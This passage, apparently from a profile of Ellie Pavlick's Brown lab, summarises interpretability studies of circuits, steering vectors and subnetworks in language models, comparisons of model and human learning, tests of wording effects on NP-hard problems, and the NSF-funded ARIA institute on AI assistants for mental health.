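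They tested the content gatherer heads separately by blocking their attention to the question. Accuracy on colors fell to 35%, about chance for three colors. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49.9%.

On the color task, GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three listed colors, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads that helped with names were also active here, but they spread their attention over all the colors, including the correct one. The researchers forced these heads, and a fourth that makes whatever it attends to less likely, to attend only to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

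This was not a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colors to suppress. A head that lowers a word's probability would also be expected to help when directed at the wrong words. The three inhibition heads are better evidence, because forcing only those raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the circuit for names.

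The overlap was smaller in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the XL heads were still mover heads, so the model may use the same method with different heads. But researchers who have mapped one task in a large model can't assume that the same heads will matter for another task.

### Recalling facts in other languages

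*Paths Not Taken* (Lu et al., 2025) applied some of the same tools to a more practical problem. Language models often get a fact right in English and wrong in another language. Meng Lu and Ruochen Zhang of Brown were joint first authors, and Eickhoff and Pavlick were co-authors. The team compiled 2,862 questions on ten kinds of fact, such as currencies and religions, in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and used them to test Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta.

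In English, the model processes a prompt like "The official religion in Thailand is" in two main steps. The word "religion" first reaches the final position, where it becomes the top prediction in the middle layers. "Buddhism" then replaces it. When the model answered correctly in another language, it seemed to follow the same steps. The English answer became the top prediction around layer 21, and a word in the prompt's language replaced it only in the last few layers.

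The model got just 21.3% of the questions right, and the researchers found two places where it went wrong:

- In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model failed to convert it.
- In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never came to the top. The word for the relation, such as "religion", reached the final position in about 33% of non-English prompts, compared with 43% of English ones.

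The conversion failures were odd because the model was a fairly good translator. When the researchers simply asked it to translate the English answers, it got 56.1% right. It used the same late layers in both cases, but the patterns of activity in them were only partly alike. So Lu and colleagues averaged the model's vectors over many translation prompts, averaged them again over many factual questions, and subtracted:

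Δ = (average for translation) − (average for recall)

Adding Δ at layer 21 during a factual question pushed the model toward its better translation route. When the English answer was already correct, the model produced the right word in 67.7% of cases, up from 39.6%.

To address the earlier failure, the researchers averaged the model's vectors from prompts that included five solved examples and added the result at layer 3 when the prompt had no examples. This made both "religion" and the correct English answer more likely to rank first. The same vector worked for all ten kinds of fact and all five non-English languages. They had not expected this, since earlier studies had used a separate vector for each task.

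With both repairs, accuracy rose by an average of 19.04 percentage points, and by 37.6 points in the language where the model had been weakest. The gains tended to be larger in Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in French and Spanish. Reading English words out of the middle layers is not fully reliable, especially early in the network, so the success of the repairs is better evidence for the English route than the words are. The evidence comes from one small model.

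The repairs beat a prompting strategy that had the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. But fine-tuning and putting five solved examples in the prompt both gave higher accuracy overall. Lu and colleagues point out that users can't be expected to supply five examples every time they look something up, but they accept that it is an open question how useful such repairs are compared with ordinary methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda wrote that his team at Google DeepMind had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks in favor of work it could test on concrete safety problems.

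### Taking a network apart

Some critics of neural networks have argued that the networks match new inputs to stored templates, whereas people break a problem into parts. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) examined whether neural networks also break problems into parts. Michael Lepori was the first author, and the lab collaborated on the paper with Thomas Serre of Brown's Carney Institute for Brain Science.

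The networks had to find the odd one out among four images. In one version, three images each showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke that rule. A network could solve this by checking for "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning what the whole combination looks like.

To tell these apart, the researchers froze a trained network and learned a mask that set some of its weights to zero. The mask was trained so that the remaining subnetwork could classify "inside" correctly whether or not the shapes touched, with a penalty for keeping unnecessary weights. The researchers then reversed the mask to remove only that subnetwork. If the network has separate parts for "inside" and "touching", the subnetwork should be good at "inside" and bad at "touching", and the rest of the network should show the opposite pattern. If the network has learned only the combination,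 this difference should not appear.

Unlike the removal tool in the 2022 concept study, a mask can pick out weights across many layers. But the researchers still have to decide in advance which subtasks to look for.

They tested two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, on three pairs of subtasks made from "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. A third kind of image network never learned the tasks well enough. For language they used BERT-Small, which had to pick out the ungrammatical sentence in a set of four. One task paired the number of the subject with the number of the verb, as in "the picture by the ministers interest people". The other paired the number of a pronoun, such as "themselves", with the number of the noun it refers to.

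Isolating a subnetwork worked in every case, but removing one gave statistically significant results for only three of the four language subtasks, three of the six ResNet50 subtasks and two of the six Wide ResNet50 subtasks. In ResNet50 trained on touching and number, for instance, "touching" had its own removable part, while "number" seemed to be spread more widely. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in BERT-Small but had no clear benefit for the image models.

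Other researchers had shown that masking can reveal a useful subnetwork even in a network with random weights, so Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks. They again found subnetworks that could do one subtask and not the other, but removing them did not produce the pattern expected from separate parts. The random ResNet50 networks fell to chance on everything, and random BERT networks often showed the reverse of the expected pattern.

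All the results for BERT-Small differed significantly from those for the random networks. Three of the six for ResNet50 did not, namely both subtasks in the inside-and-touching task and "number" when paired with touching. The comparison also slightly favored the trained networks, because the researchers searched for the mask settings that made each trained network's parts look most separate, then reused those settings on the random networks. The evidence for separable parts is therefore fairly good for the language model and mixed for the image models.

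### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It collects cases in which probes, circuit discovery and other causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. As a basic remedy, it proposes running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and comparing the results.

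Lepori and colleagues had included a random network almost three years earlier, and it changed how half of their ResNet50 results should be read. Neither of the studies by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick included one. The vector study compared the altered model with the normal one, and the circuit study used randomly chosen heads and dissimilar tasks for comparison. Lu and colleagues mainly compared their repairs with the unmodified model, prompting and fine-tuning.

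This omission is not very serious for the vector and the language repairs. A random network has no link between China and Beijing, so adding a vector to it would be very unlikely to produce the right capital for one country after another. These studies also tested their explanations on new inputs, where a pattern found by chance should fail.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the random-network test a low bar, and its other objection is harder to answer. A large network may have several pathways that could each produce the same answer on their own. Researchers can then find several incompatible explanations that all pass the usual tests, and comparing the network with a random one won't help them choose. The paper recommends using more varied interventions and reporting every explanation that still fits instead of picking one.

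This applies most directly to the circuit study, in which Merullo and colleagues showed that forcing certain heads to attend to the wrong colors changed later heads as predicted. That is a stronger test than switching a head off. They compared the content gatherer heads with random heads, but made no such comparison for the repair that raised accuracy to 93.7%. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colors would show how much of that gain depends on the inhibition heads.

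## Comparing models with people, and the ARIA institute, 2024 to 2026

Once researchers could trace a computation inside a network, they could ask whether the brain does something similar. Pavlick's main collaborator in this work is Michael Frank, who directs the Center for Computational Brain Science at Brown's Carney Institute and builds computer models of how people learn and make decisions.

### Memory with gates

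Working memory is the short-term store people use to keep something like a phone number in mind. In models of working memory that Frank helped develop, an input gate controls whether and where a new item is stored, and an output gate controls which item is retrieved. The modelers designed these gates into the models, but transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and GPT, have no built-in gates of this kind.

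In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a task that requires gating. The model received a series of symbols, each with an instruction to store it in one of two slots or ignore it, and had to indicate whether each symbol matched the current content of its slot. It was correct on every test item.

An attention head compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at earlier ones, and draws information from those that match. When the researchers changed only a stored symbol's key, as if its instruction had been "ignore", the network's attention moved away from that symbol every time. When they changed the query to name the other slot, attention moved to that slot's symbol. So the keys worked like input gates and the queries like output gates.

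The researchers then trained 20 more networks the same way. All of them scored at least 94%, but some failed the gating tests, so there must be other ways to do the task nearly as well. A transformer can also access all of its earlier input, which human working memory can't do.

### Blocked and shuffled examples

People can work out a rule from a few examples, such as how a knight moves in chess, or build up a skill slowly, such as judging a chess position. They tend to learn better from related examples grouped in blocks when the task has a simple rule, and from shuffled examples when it doesn't. Psychologists have often explained this by proposing two separate learning systems.

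In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) tested whether a single network could produce both patterns. Jake Russin, who led the study, is a postdoctoral researcher in both Frank's and Pavlick's labs. Networks also learn in two ways. In-weight learning adjusts the network's weights a little after each error. In-context learning picks up the task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. For example, a language model that reads "strawberry → red, banana → yellow" can then complete "plum" with "purple".

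One of the tasks came from an earlier experiment in which people learned where colored animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. The color determined one coordinate and the animal the other. Participants studied 9 of the 25 combinations, one full row and one full column, then had to place the other 16. Someone who had seen a blue elephant and a red alligator could work out where a blue alligator should go.

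One group of participants saw the whole row before the column, or the reverse. The other group saw the nine examples in shuffled order. In the blocked group, 47 of 58 people (81%) could place the new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) in the shuffled group. Russin and colleagues took these figures from the earlier experiment and recruited no participants of their own.

They gave networks the same task and added a version with the grid rotated 45 degrees. This version had no simple rule, because changing either the color or the animal changed both coordinates.

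| Learner | Simple rule | Rotated, no simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | Better with blocks | Not tested on this task; better with shuffling on a similar one |
| Network using in-weight learning only | Better with shuffling, but fails on new combinations | Better with shuffling |
| Network using both kinds of learning | Better with blocks | Better with shuffling |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, from examples in the prompt | Better with blocks | Poor |

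The first network started from random weights and could learn only by changing them. When the examples were blocked, learning the second block overwrote what the network had learned from the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

The researchers produced in-context learning by training networks on many similar tasks, 12,000 according to Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025). The networks could then learn a new task from its examples while their weights stayed frozen. Pavlick compared this to learning board games, where the first one takes a while to figure out but the hundredth is quick. In-context learning failed on the rotated grid, and the networks made many errors. Those errors changed the weights, and the advantage of shuffling came back.

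The networks' match with people is less impressive because the networks did better with blocks only after the researchers had trained them on blocked examples. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are better evidence, since nobody had trained them for the task. Russin and colleagues suspect that these models do better with blocks because people tend to write about related things together. They leave open whether people do better with blocks for a similar reason or because of the way the brain is built. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports limits on what models can do with in-context learning.

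Another result depends less on the choice of training examples. Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's attention to some of the examples, to imitate a person with too much to keep in mind. The network learned more slowly and made more errors, but it remembered more once the examples were removed. Earlier studies had found the same trade-off in people, along with weaker error signals in the brain when working memory could handle the task. Both people and the network make fewer errors when they learn quickly, so they store less in long-term memory.

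### Learning the rule behind a word

Comparisons like these need good evidence about people, which the lab did not always have. In their 2021 study of prompts, Webson and Pavlick took it as a bad sign that models did well with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues later gave people similar prompts in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) and found that they also ignored irrelevant instructions and did well. But people faithfully followed misleading instructions and the models didn't, so the original criticism held only for misleading instructions.

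In a study from early 2026, Pavlick, Roman Feiman and colleagues gave people and language models the same task. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026), participants had to learn the meaning of an unfamiliar adjective by picking out the shapes it described. The shapes varied in size and color, and the adjective might mean "blue", for example, or "blue or a triangle". After each choice, participants learned whether they were right and could revise their guess. The models labeled shapes in the same way. The Debrief, apparently describing the same study, reports that it comprised four experiments and appeared in the *Journal of Memory and Language*.

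Both people and models eventually found the rule or something very close to it. Feiman was more interested in how they got there, including their mistakes. On average, the language models' answers, right or wrong, were closer to people's than those of the other computational models. Feiman said the study had changed his mind about an argument, common in cognitive science since the 1980s, that neural networks would never manage logical reasoning. Five years earlier, he and Pavlick had found that most of their tiny language models could not fully separate "and" from "or".

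David Badre, who chairs Brown's department of cognitive and psychological sciences and was not involved, thought the results suggested that models rely on computations similar to people's. The behavior alone can't support that conclusion. Russin, also not involved, pointed out that language models learn to predict what people write, so they may simply have learned to imitate people. To tell the difference, researchers would have to find the rule inside a model, change it and see whether the answers change too, as the lab did with capital cities.

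### The same problem in everyday words

A model can resemble people on one task and still depend heavily on the wording of another. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025), a collaboration with Saarland University in Germany, tested the effect of wording on three classic NP-hard problems. In practice, NP-hard means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

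- **Graph coloring:** color a set of points with as few colors as possible so that no two connected points match. In everyday wording, a host wants to hold as few birthday parties as possible without inviting two exes to the same one.
- **Knapsack:** choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. In everyday wording, a tourist chooses which sights to see in a limited number of hours in Paris.
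- **Traveling salesman:** find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In everyday wording, a United Nations employee seats representatives around a table to keep political tension low.

Each problem had three everyday versions with the same numbers as the textbook version, so a model that worked from the problem's structure should do equally well on all four. The researchers also inverted each textbook problem, for example by forbidding *unconnected* points from having the same color, and adjusted the numbers to keep it equally hard. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of randomly generated problems for which two of the models found the best possible answer.

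| Model and method | Problem | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step from one example | Graph coloring | 60 | 55 | 1 |
| | Knapsack | 50 | 48 | 45 |
| | Traveling salesman | 37 | 28 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, writing code for a separate solver | Graph coloring | 56 | 12 | 15 |
| | Knapsack | 89 | 82 | 89 |
| | Traveling salesman | 86 | 49 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no example | Graph coloring | 100 | 97 | 38 |
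| | Knapsack | 63 | 62 | 67 |
| | Traveling salesman | 35 | 23 | 28 |

Across the three models in their non-reasoning modes, everyday wording lowered the average score in 32 of 36 comparisons, but usually not by much. Only two of the drops were larger than 20 points, and in both GPT-4o was writing code. Inversion lowered scores by more than 20 points in 14 of the 36 comparisons. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step from an example, only 10% of its failures on inverted problems would have been correct answers to the originals, which suggests that it usually wasn't overlooking the changed word and solving the familiar problem.

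DeepSeek-R1 was trained to reason at length before answering, and everyday wording made little difference to its scores on two of the three problems. Duchnowski and colleagues still considered those scores too erratic for a robust reasoner. They reviewed 100 of its failed attempts without code and found that 93 had reached the length limit before the model produced a final answer.

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The researchers also didn't test people, who might find the inverted problems confusing too.

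Poor scores can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) revisited tests on which language models had done badly without extra training. They found that tuning only the small share of parameters that encode the input was enough for near-perfect scores. But the improvement did not always carry over to other datasets, so they left open whether such a model counts as an abstract reasoner.

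### The ARIA institute

Pavlick also directs the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), a national consortium based at Brown. It is separate from the LUNAR Lab, though Frank and Feiman also take part. The study by Russin and colleagues came out a month after ARIA was announced, but the Office of Naval Research and the National Institute of General Medical Sciences funded it.

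The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the five-year, $20 million grant for ARIA on July 29, 2025, as part of a $100 million investment in five AI institutes. According to Brown University, the investment fits the White House's AI Action Plan. Pavlick said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown awarded $20 million to lead artificial intelligence research institute* that the team had applied "years ago", before the change of administration, and that uncertainty at the NSF had greatly delayed the answer.

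ARIA's co-director is Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown computer scientist who also runs the university's center for responsible technology. Lisa Marsch leads its work on behavioral and mental health. ARIA's partners include Dartmouth, Colby College, Carnegie Mellon, New York University, the Santa Fe Institute and the research institute Data & Society. Additional collaborators include Google and the National Institutes of Health.

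A project summary from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health divides the research into grounding, instructability and alignment. Grounding is broader here than in the lab's studies of colors and verbs, and includes learning efficiently and building models of cause and effect. Instructability covers trust, how people interact with AI, and ways to describe what happens inside a model. The alignment work is meant to define alignment and find ways to measure it.

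Pavlick chose mental health because it combines many of the hardest problems in AI. An assistant for someone in distress has to understand that person, anticipate the effects of its own behavior, and explain its recommendations. There is also a practical need, since more than one in five Americans has a mood, anxiety or substance use disorder and many can't get or afford treatment. People already take such problems to chatbots, so Pavlick wants short-term safeguards, for example against replies that reinforce delusions, alongside the longer research. Frank said the aim was to help therapists, not replace them. Julia Netter, a Brown ethicist outside ARIA, thought the institute had "the right approach" but warned that its users would be very vulnerable and that anything it produced should be well tested.

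ARIA held its launch on November 20 and 21, 2025. Pavlick said there were probably 40 themes the team could pursue and that it wanted to settle on about five. Brown University (2025) listed interpretability, adapting to different users and situations, and involving affected people in the design as themes. The researchers also discussed rating the trustworthiness of mental health systems, much as the American magazine *Consumer Reports* rates products.

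By late 2026, ARIA had helped fund *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), about language models as mental health infrastructure, and *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026). Both are more about how people use AI than about the mechanisms inside it. The grant runs until September 2030, so it is early to judge the plan for a new generation of assistants.

### What to build, and what models already have

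AI researchers often use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what people intend. Pavlick used the term more broadly in the July announcement, where she called ARIA's work an alignment question and meant "how to build technology that is ultimately good for society". An assistant that agrees with a user's delusions may be doing what the user wants, but would still fail to meet that standard.

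In the same announcement, Pavlick said that being able to build a system doesn't mean it should exist, since some would bring no net benefit. She could imagine a smartwatch that collects data on someone's behavior and body and offers nudges, but saw open questions about privacy, accuracy and when to involve a therapist. She did not name any kind of system she would rule out.

The announcement also states that today's language models, unlike humans, "don't have a mental model of the world around them" and don't understand chains of cause and effect. The university wrote this sentence itself rather than quoting Pavlick. Taken literally, it is hard to reconcile with the lab's evidence of internal structure in language models, such as the vector that turns countries into their capitals.

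In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on navigation in a simple grid world, giving it only the starting layout, an instruction and the sequence of actions. Probes could reconstruct later layouts fairly well from the network's internal activity, which suggests that it had formed something like a model of the grid world. In *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, the slides for a November 2024 talk, Pavlick (2024) wrote that transformers "aren't just webs of associations" and listed memory registers and interpretable algorithms among the things researchers had found in them.

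Still, knowing capitals is very different from knowing how a remark will affect someone in distress. The grid-world network was not a general language model, and probes can't show that it used the layouts they found. Pavlick's statements in the announcement are more careful than the university's sentence. She said that a system for vulnerable people needs "a deep causal understanding of the world", and that ARIA would study how people develop this and how to give AI something similar. Current models could have the kinds of structure her lab has found and still fall well short of that understanding.
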